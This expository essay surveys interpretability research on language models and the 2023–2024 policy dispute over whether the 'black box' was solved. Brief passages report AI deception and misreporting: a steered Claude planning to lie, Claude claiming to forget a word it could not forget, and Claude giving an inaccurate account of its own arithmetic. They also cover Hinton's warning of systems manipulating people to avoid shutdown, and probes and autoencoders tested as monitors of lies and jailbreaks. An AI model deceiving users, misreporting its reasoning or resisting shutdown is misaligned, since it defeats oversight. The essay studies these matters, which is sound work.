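Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used a stronger comparison based on static word embeddings. These represent each word as a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words it tends to appear with, regardless of context. By averaging the lists for the words in each name, Barenholtz predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, and people's years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Llama 2 did considerably better, but its advantage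 was mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, every method ordered the items poorly.

Part of Llama 2's advantage also came from working out which place or person a name refers to. When Barenholtz used static lists of numbers representing specific Wikipedia articles instead of words, they matched the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at predicting years of death. These results revive the worry that probes rely on country features, since a probe that mostly sorts places by country is weak evidence of a map inside the model.

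A model can have a map because it has learned which words go together. It doesn't follow that it has learned only "superficial statistics", because the statistics of text can themselves have the shape of a map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that word-embedding models trained on text with certain regularities arrange places on a curved sheet and historical dates along a curve, and reports similar shapes in large language models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used a new kind of probe on Gurnee and Tegmark's data and found such structures for release dates and American places inside the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. This fits Piantadosi and Hill's argument that a learner can work back from text to some of the structure behind it.

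Most of the evidence so far shows that information can be decoded from a model's activations. To find evidence that the model uses this information, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons, the units whose outputs feed into the activations, that aligned with the probes' directions. They fixed one "time neuron" in the 7-billion-weight model at different values while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film and book were written. Changing the value changed the predicted decade in all three cases. Switching off one "space neuron" worsened the model's predictions most in passages about local climates, and switching off another worsened them most where the next word was often "Europe".

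These interventions show that some neurons sensitive to time and place affect the output, but not that the model uses the whole map, for example to work out which of two towns is further north. The study doesn't establish whether the activations represent the places themselves or how people write about them, and it doesn't test understanding.

### Searching for truth without labels

Researchers can use an atlas to check a probe that predicts latitude. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues wanted a method that would also work when nobody knows the answers. They were concerned that a model trained to imitate people will repeat their mistakes, and that a model trained to earn high ratings may give false answers that raters can't detect. They proposed reading the answer from the model's activations instead of its output.

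Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researchers take a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They record the model's activations for both versions, then subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Finally, they fit a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and minimises

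L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the questions. The first part penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises sitting on the fence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Nobody tells the probe which answers are correct.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. They left one model out of the average because it had trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, a probe trained without labels was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. A probe fitted to Amazon reviews did about as well on other kinds of question as probes fitted to those questions, so it wasn't relying on quirks of the reviews.

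The most striking result came from putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy stayed about the same, at 82.1 per cent before and 83.8 per cent after. The unfamiliar format may have confused UnifiedQA, whether or not the added answers were wrong, since Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect. Most of the models weren't misled by the added questions. The result therefore doesn't establish that UnifiedQA knew the right answer when it gave the wrong one.

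Burns and colleagues showed that information about correct answers can be decoded without labels. They didn't intervene on the direction, so they didn't show that the models use it. They also didn't test any model that was lying.

A more basic problem is that other properties besides truth also flip between the two versions of a question. Suppose each question includes Alice's opinion on whether the answer is yes or no. Exactly one version in each pair then agrees with Alice, so a probe that tracks agreement with her can achieve a perfect score on L. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues more generally that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the versions, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

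### What a truth direction tracks

To reduce such ambiguities, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used short, uncontroversial statements known to be true or false. The statements were about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger, and many were also negated with "not". In the larger Llama 2 models, the internal representations of true and false statements of the same kind separated clearly along a line.

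True and false statements of one kind may separate only because they are worded differently, so the important test was whether probes also worked on other kinds of statement. Probes fitted to comparisons of numbers, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", classified Spanish translations with over 95 per cent accuracy in the models with 13 and 70 billion weights. Garg's reanalysis supports this result. Wording alone predicted truth at least 97 per cent of the time within the number datasets, so a high score there is weak evidence that a probe detects truth. But a classifier trained on the wording of the number comparisons got only 49 per cent of the translations right, compared with 97 per cent for the probes.

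A model trained to predict text might also track how likely a statement is, and true statements are often more likely than false ones. This link breaks when a statement contains the word "not". After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama 2 model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, although that makes the statement false. Probes that Marks and Tegmark fitted to text that was merely likely or unlikely did worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tended to be false. The truth probes therefore detect something other than likelihood.

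For the intervention, they took the average activation for true statements, μ⁺, and the average for false ones, μ⁻, and used the difference

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

as the truth direction. They added θ to the activations for false Spanish translations and asked the model to label them. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones. A direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-weight model, and 0.97 when they subtracted it to make true statements look false. Directions from a standard way of fitting probes scored only 0.33 and 0.52, even though those probes classified the translations about as accurately.

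This is evidence that the model uses the direction, but it is weaker than it looks because the direction for merely likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test. Truth and likelihood are almost perfectly correlated in the Spanish translations, so the test can't cleanly separate them, and Marks and Tegmark say they can't explain why the likelihood direction worked so well. They also accept that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with such simple statements.

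Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give one reason such a direction might develop. They trained a tiny one-layer model on text in which true statements appeared with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised facts, and much later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions of what came next. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, this supports the claim that the direction represents truth, because training kept it for tracking whether statements are true. But a model that learns its facts from text could gain the same benefit from tracking whether a statement agrees with most of that text.

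Later studies found that the truth direction depends on where and how researchers look for it. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted to plain statements classified such statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer. They got negated statements almost exactly backwards until about the tenth layer, but this problem disappeared in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change between layers and suggested that a model may first track whether terms are closely associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are whether or not the sentence contains "not".

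*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for truthfulness generally failed to transfer between tasks in three newer models. Marks and Tegmark had limited their claim to factual statements and set aside whether a model answers questions correctly, so this result doesn't directly contradict theirs. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have some directions that distinguish true from false across many subjects and others that do so only in one, which could reconcile the results. Its probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, including logical and fictional truth, but failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

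That failure matters for the claim that a truth direction reveals what a model believes, since these directions are only partly uniform across subjects. It also matters for using truth probes as lie detectors. Chatbot training moved sycophantic lying further from the other kinds of truth, so a probe fitted to plain facts may be least reliable in the chatbots people use.

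## How the findings entered politics, 2023–2024

By late 2023, researchers could recover the state of the board from one small game-playing network and a rough map from Llama 2, but nobody could explain how a large language model arrived at an ordinary answer. That November and December, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president and a Senate forum that the AI industry had solved this problem. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Geoffrey Hinton had also publicly agreed that language models understand the world, and Hinton was warning that such systems might escape human control.

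### The claim that the black box was open

Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, including developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. A few days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, the firm published a letter to him defending open-source AI. The letter said that people who want safety rules often call AI models "black boxes", because nobody can see the logic behind their conclusions. It asserted that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. The signatories included Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen.

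The firm used the same sentence in its written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. On 6 December 2023 one of its partners, Martin Casado, submitted a close variant to a US Senate forum on AI risk, writing that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). He named no study that had solved it, although in his opening paragraph he asked for "factual, data-driven analysis" in place of speculation.

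The first half of the claim, that researchers can now see the logic behind a model's conclusions, was false. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. (Yudkowsky and Soares think advanced AI could kill everyone, so the website is not neutral about Andreessen Horowitz.) Deep Blue's engineers could state what every number in the program meant and predict the effect of changing one. Nobody had come close to this with a language model. Even in Othello-GPT, the internal board did not account for everything the model did.

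In 2024, the research lab Transluce studied why Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce had collected the kinds of text that most strongly activated each neuron in the model, and had trained another AI to summarise them in English. Some of the neurons that were most active on the word "bigger" had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. In dates and Bible verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to dates and verses, the model answered correctly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that a programmer who found the same mistake in a five-line program could have fixed it without any such ingenuity. The experiment was one of the better results of 2024 and is good evidence that the model was using those associations, but it explains only one error in one model.

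The second half of the claim doesn't follow from the first. Even if researchers could read a model's reasoning, someone would still have to read it, find the fault and repair it, and users would have to adopt the repaired version. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Adriano Koshiyama, who runs an AI auditing company, described open-source facial recognition software in which academics had repeatedly found racial and gender bias. Both the software and the evidence of bias were public, but nobody had fixed the models and people were still using them.

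Casado compared open source, in which thousands of people "pore over each line" of code, to peer review. This works for ordinary software because programmers write code that other programmers can follow. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which no programmer wrote. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, told the Lords committee that openness doesn't help much if a system is too complex to understand. He said he would learn nothing from looking at two billion neuron weightings, and wanted developers to disclose information a regulator could use, such as whether the training data resembles the situations in which people will use the model.

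Casado's statement also makes three arguments against restricting open source that don't depend on whether models are transparent: restrictions would entrench large companies, shut academics out of research and help China. *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* describes open source as a laboratory for researchers who can't afford to build large models themselves. That argument is stronger if researchers still don't understand how models work internally. Gurnee and Tegmark, for example, could look for maps inside Llama 2 only because Meta had released its weights.

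### Rebuttals, concessions and blame

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and had led the reanalysis of Othello-GPT, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda described the models his team studies as "mysterious black boxes". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work" was quite accurate.

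The blogger Scott Alexander went further in February 2024, writing in a passage reproduced on Scene Wiki's *A16Z* that no AI researcher would support the claim, and that the firm either didn't understand the field it invested in or was committing perjury. The first part is too strong, since LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, had signed the letter to Biden, although a signature doesn't prove that the signer checked every sentence. Carmack later said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", but that he didn't care much about the issue. Casado also acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true. Both admissions were public by June 2024. *If Anyone Builds It* reports no known request by the firm or any signatory for the US or UK government to correct the record.

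Casado's position on this claim about model internals is on record both before and after it changed. No new finding caused the change. The evidence against the claim was the same in December 2023 as in June 2024, but in between, people had publicly challenged the firm.

Researchers also argued about whether they were to blame when people in government came to believe that interpretability was solved. In May 2024 Anthropic published a large study of interpretable features inside one of its Claude models. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, argued online that researchers have to ask where officials got this idea. He thought that statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to it, and asked researchers to write defensively, so that others could not easily misuse their words. He admitted that this would be a burden and might not be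 worth the effort.

One commenter pointed out in reply that Anthropic's team had clearly said the problem was far from solved. Chris Olah, the team's leader, had just told the *New York Times* that "lots of other challenges" remained, although he also said that the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock. Another commenter blamed only Andreessen Horowitz. Casper accepted that these points were basically fair.

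The firm made its claims in 2023, so the publicity around Anthropic's work in May 2024 can't have prompted them. An earlier Anthropic study of features, published in October 2023, shortly before the letter to Biden, could have encouraged the firm. Whether that study could have influenced the Lords evidence is less clear. UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the inquiry's web page, gives the deadline for submissions as 5 September 2023, whereas If Anyone Builds It places the evidence after the letter. The firm cited no research in the disputed sentence, so nobody can say which advances it meant. Casper's advice may still be sensible, because an ambitious headline is easier to quote than the limitations section. But a careful reader of any of these studies would not have concluded that the problem was solved.

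Casper and Nanda joined Sharkey and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities in setting out the field's unsolved problems in January 2025. A month earlier, a16z partner Martin Casado had published a commentary in *Fortune*, headlined as a call for governments to base AI policy "on evidence, not existential angst".

### Ng and Hinton on whether models understand

Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make language models possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In June he recorded a conversation with Ng, who had co-founded the Google Brain research team and now ran an AI education company. According to Ng, they agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus about risk, as climate scientists have about climate change, and that AI models understand the world. Ng hoped that settling technical questions, such as whether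 models understand, would make it easier to agree about risk.

In August, Ng gave his reasons in his newsletter, *The Batch*. He accepted that there is no agreed scientific test for whether a system really understands, which makes the question partly philosophical. But he found Othello-GPT a compelling demonstration that language models build models of the world and don't just parrot words, so he was comfortable saying that they understand the world to some extent.

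Ng's argument has two steps. The first goes from a network trained on Othello to language models such as ChatGPT. This step is weak because text doesn't determine the facts about the world the way a list of moves determines the board. The maps in Llama 2 would have been more relevant, but Gurnee and Tegmark didn't report them until October. The second step goes from having a world model to understanding, and whether it works depends on what "understanding" means. Anyone who thinks understanding consists in having the right internal representations can accept it, at least for Othello. Ng reasonably qualified his claim with "to some extent," and the argument supports little more than that.

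Hinton relied more on what models could do. On the American television programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023, he described asking GPT-4 how a homeowner could have every room white in two years' time, if the rooms are now white, blue or yellow and yellow paint fades to white within a year. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones to fade, which Hinton took as a sign of understanding. But this is evidence about behaviour, and a critic like Bender could reply that a model might produce the answer without representing a house at all. Answering that objection would require looking for the colours of the rooms in the model's activations, changing one, and seeing whether the advice changed too.

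Hinton warned that AI systems might become more intelligent than people, modify themselves by writing their own code, and manipulate anyone who tried to switch them off. Understanding would make some of this easier, because a system with a good model of people can deceive them more effectively. But for a loss of control, the system would also need aims that conflict with human interests and the ability to pursue them over a long period despite resistance. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly told the Lords committee that the language models of 2023 could not make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this.

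Ng said that he struggled to see how AI could cause human extinction. He had hoped that agreement about whether models understand the world would lead to agreement about risk, but he and Hinton agreed that models do understand it and still drew opposite conclusions about the danger. Their disagreement must have been about something else, such as whether AI systems would acquire harmful aims and whether people could stop them.

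### What the official reports made of it

In *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cites Andreessen Horowitz on competition with China, the danger of a "government-protected cartel" of large AI companies, and the distraction caused by talk of existential risk. The committee does not accept the firm's account of the black box. Citing the charity Sense about Science, it explains that people call a model a black box because it is "not always possible to trace exactly how a model uses a particular input", and adds that researchers are trying to improve this. When it returns to the difficulty of interpreting models, it cites other evidence, including submissions from Microsoft and Google.

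The committee concluded that it was too early to consider using language models in critical infrastructure or the legal system, partly because of their opacity. It warned that if a model connected to the electricity or water supply suddenly failed, engineers might find the fault extremely difficult to correct. McDermid had contrasted language models with aviation software, which engineers design so that they can find faults quickly. After a computer failure disrupted British air traffic control in 2014, engineers found the bug within 45 minutes. McDermid did not think this sort of analysis was possible yet for language models and wanted it to be a research priority.

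This conclusion would change, at least in part, if Andreessen Horowitz had been right. Engineers who could trace a failure to its cause would have one less reason to keep language models out of power stations. The argument depends on whether people can find and use a model's internal structure, not on whether the model understands electricity.

The committee said little about what models represent. It wrote that language models are designed around "probability and plausibility" rather than accurate assessments of the real world, and that this is partly why they invent answers. That fairly describes how developers train them but doesn't settle what training produces, since Marks and Tegmark had found that Llama 2 distinguishes true statements from merely likely ones in some cases. The committee's footnote on interpretability research and related improvements cites only a survey of challenges,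 a paper on agents that learn from verbal feedback and one on models that criticise their own output. One witness offered something close to a theory of representation, telling the committee that machine learning had advanced by using human data "to reconstruct what human thinking is", according to a UK Parliament transcript. Piantadosi and Hill would have agreed with this idea, but the committee didn't pursue it.

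The committee also cites the "stochastic parrots" paper to support warnings that language models may worsen inequality and environmental harm, and that their training data may contain biases. It does not cite the paper for its claim about meaning, and none of these warnings depends on that claim.

The UK government's discussion paper on frontier AI, published in October 2023 for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, was one of the committee's main sources. The committee cited it to show that companies have little commercial incentive to build in safeguards and that there were no agreed standard safety benchmarks. Both points would hold even if a model had no internal world model. The committee also cited the government's work when describing how people might lose control of a capable machine that "pursues its own objectives". This concern does depend on the machine's internals, because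 a system must in some sense have an objective to pursue one. The committee did not ask how anyone would find out whether a system had one. It judged that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly unlikely to within ten.

At the Bletchley summit, governments also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio chaired it. He had taken part in the same Senate forum as Casado, according to the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The interim edition, published in May 2024, contradicted what Casado had told the senators. It described the inner workings of general-purpose models as largely inscrutable, even to their developers, and called interpretability research nascent despite recent progress. It also recorded the view of some researchers that existing systems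 lacked flexible world models for making predictions. That view mattered to the report's forecasts because, if it was right, making models larger would not be enough to reach human-level performance, and governments would have more time to prepare.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener to prevent the most powerful AI models from causing mass casualties or comparable harm. It would have required developers to write and follow safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Whether the bill covered a developer depended on how much computing power it used and how much it spent on training, with a spending threshold of $100 million for new models.

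In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) listed seven objections. Among them were that the thresholds would soon catch startups, since the computing power used for training was growing about fourfold each year, that the "kill switch" requirement was excessive, and that the bill would unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. Wiener's replies, as the letter reports them, were about the $100 million threshold, the legal meaning of perjury, and whether technology companies would leave San Francisco. None of these points depends on what a model represents internally.

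Two of the firm's objections are difficult to reconcile with its claim the year before that recent advances had revealed the logic behind models' conclusions. It complained that auditors would have no standard measures for judging whether a model was safe. It also complained that company officers would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms a model might cause and how likely its safeguards were to fail, when such judgments are inherently imprecise. If the earlier claim had been true, auditors and officers would have had much more evidence to use. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, because someone could understand a model perfectly and still be unable to predict what criminals would do with it. But the objections are far more persuasive if no one can yet explain how models reach their conclusions.

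The bill's supporters didn't rely on findings about model internals either. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig backed the bill in a public letter, calling it light-touch compared with the scale of the risks. Ng campaigned against it. He argued that governments should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology, just as they treat an electric motor in a blender differently from one in a guided bomb. This argument was consistent with his unchanged view of Othello-GPT, since someone can build a dangerous application from a model whether or not the model understands. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings.

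## Concept features in large models, and the evidence against them, 2023–2026

While California was debating SB 1047, interpretability researchers were arguing about Anthropic's May 2024 study of features inside Claude. Stephen Casper feared that officials would misread its headline result. The study used sparse autoencoders, which, unlike probes, need no labels and so might reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for. But by 2025, some of the researchers who had committed most to the method were finding that simple probes did better on a practical task.

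### More concepts than neurons

Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to find a concept by looking at single neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread across many neurons. The directions can't all be at right angles, so the features interfere, but the interference does little harm if only a few features are active at once.

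Suppose a network has two neurons and needs three features. It can space their directions evenly around a circle:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so a network that sets negative values to zero recovers the right feature. If all three are active with equal strength, they cancel out to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Someone who examined only the first neuron would see it respond to all three features.

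A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations. Its first layer calculates a strength for each of a large number of candidate features and sets any negative strength to zero. Its second layer multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, to rebuild the original activation x as closely as possible:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and b is a constant. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet minimises

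L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over many activations. The first part is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty that grows with the strength of every active feature, and the researchers choose λ to set how heavily it counts. Including the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, closes a loophole, because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

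In the two-neuron example, strengths of 2, 0 and 0 rebuild (2, 0) perfectly, but so do strengths of 3, 1 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the single feature and 0.5 for all three, so training favours using one feature. The penalty also makes strengths too low. A strength of 1.95 gives a total loss of 0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975, slightly less than the 0.2 for the correct strength of 2. Templeton and colleagues call this problem shrinkage and believe it significantly harms the method.

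The formula doesn't measure whether a person can understand the features or whether the model uses them, so researchers have to test both afterwards.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues began with a language model that had only one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion of the model's activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Some of those features responded to Arabic script, some to DNA sequences and some to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

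One of the researchers rated features and neurons for how well a simple explanation fitted them, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. As a control, the team randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the result. Most of the features they could interpret there responded to single tokens, so the richer features in the original model must have come from what it had learned.

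The autoencoder also revealed a distinction that nobody had been looking for. It had one feature for base64 when it had 512 features in total, and three when it had 4,096. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text.

When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement those neurons made to its predictions. They warn that this figure may overstate how well the method works, since each further percentage point is likely to require more features than the last.

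Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was selling to the public. They trained three autoencoders on its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the largest, 65 per cent of the features were "dead", meaning they were not active on any of 10 million sample tokens, which left about 12 million live features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

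One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages, and also in photographs, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the feature as a specific combination of neurons that activates when the model encounters a mention or picture of the bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public try a version of the modified model for 24 hours in May 2024.

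The demonstration shows that the direction can control the output. It is weaker evidence of how the model uses the feature when someone asks for directions to San Francisco, because the feature never reaches ten times its normal maximum in ordinary use. Better evidence comes from another feature, which responded to bugs in three programming languages but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Strengthening it made Claude report an error in correct code, and reversing it made Claude predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

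To see which features matter at their normal strengths, Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off features one at a time. The five features that most affected the answer, Sacramento, represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, and three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the most effect. A regulator who required companies to log the most active features would therefore miss much of what determines the answer. The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

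The features that attracted most attention concerned deception and bias. Strengthening a feature for secrecy made Claude write a plan to lie to the user in its reasoning. In another test, a user asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude replied that it had, although this kind of model can't forget a word on request. Strengthening a feature for internal conflict, or one for honesty, made Claude reveal the word and say that it couldn't forget it. Strengthening a feature for discussions of gender imbalance in professions made Claude use "she" for a nurse. Strengthening a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum made Claude alternate between racist abuse and condemning itself for it.

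These findings do not show that Claude is deceptive or hateful in normal use. As Templeton and colleagues point out, knowing about lies is different from being able to lie, and both are different from lying. A model that has read thousands of stories about betrayal will probably have a feature for betrayal. So even if Claude does contain a deception feature, that alone does not justify restricting it.

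An argument for using such features to monitor a model also depends on the features activating when the model actually deceives someone, and on the autoencoder having found all the relevant ones. Templeton and colleagues think their set of features was probably "orders of magnitude short" of complete, and that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take more computing power than training Claude took.

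### Tracing the steps to an answer

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps a model takes from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't show. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out the method in detail in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a "replacement model" that imitates parts of the original using features that people can interpret more easily. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output. People still have to do much of the labelling, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping related features takes significant manual work.

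Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features across all its layers. The model completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or derived it in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. The graph contained both the two-step route and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

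The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues had to check it against Claude itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced California's capital.

An intermediate step like Texas doesn't seem to be unique to the Dallas question. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features in such graphs, and it found the intermediate step for 97 of 100 questions about capitals. This shows that the step usually appears in the graph, but not that the model answering the questions depends on it each time.

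The other well-known example is about poetry. Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit" to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, although a model that predicts one word at a time might be expected to choose its rhyme only at the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time.

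This is good evidence that text prediction can produce planning over the length of a line. It doesn't show that a model can pursue an aim for months against resistance, as Hinton's warning about loss of control requires. Lindsey and colleagues also found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed the planning in the rest or because Claude doesn't always plan.

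Their results also bear on whether a regulator could find out how a model reached a decision by asking it. Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer while separately working out that it must end in 5. When asked how it had done this, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That is a correct way to do the sum, but it did not match the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Even in those cases, they explain only a small fraction of what the model is doing. The method does not explain why the model directs its attention to particular parts of the text, although this was a crucial part of the calculation in some of their examples. They warn that finding no sign of danger with the method would be only very modest evidence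 that a model was safe.

### When simple probes did better

In the same month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published disappointing results on autoencoders. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare an autoencoder with, so they tested whether autoencoders helped with a practical task. They chose detecting harmful requests from users, including requests disguised by "jailbreaks", which are wordings designed to get round a model's refusals.

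The team trained detectors for Gemma 2, a Google model, on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters. The researchers expected a detector using a few well-chosen features to work better on new prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which can pick up accidental patterns.

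The autoencoder features were worse than a linear probe at separating harmful from harmless requests. The probe was nearly perfect, even on new prompts. No single autoencoder feature could separate the two kinds of request, even in the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it was distinctly less accurate on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests that the autoencoder loses some of the relevant information.

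The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team corrected this before running the comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect brackets.

Smith and colleagues concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field and gave research on them a lower priority. They based this decision on their own work and several other projects, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simpler methods could match autoencoders even at spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same team described being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong method to compare them with.

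Marks, who had co-written *The Geometry of Truth*, criticized DeepMind's reasoning. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better detectors. He thought the experiment instead tested whether a detector works better on new data if it relies on only a few sensible concepts. Another commenter suggested that the model's own concept might differ slightly from "harmful intent" as researchers label it. On either view, the test provides little evidence about whether autoencoders find the model's own concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a large gap still counts against the method. Both points seem right, which makes the result strong evidence against relying on today's autoencoders as safety monitors but weaker evidence about what models represent.

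A later test avoided this ambiguity by using artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The similar figure for Claude 3 Sonnet's autoencoders, at least 65 per cent, is therefore weak evidence on its own that they found the right features. The experiments on the Golden Gate Bridge and on bugs in code are stronger evidence, but only for the features that researchers tested.

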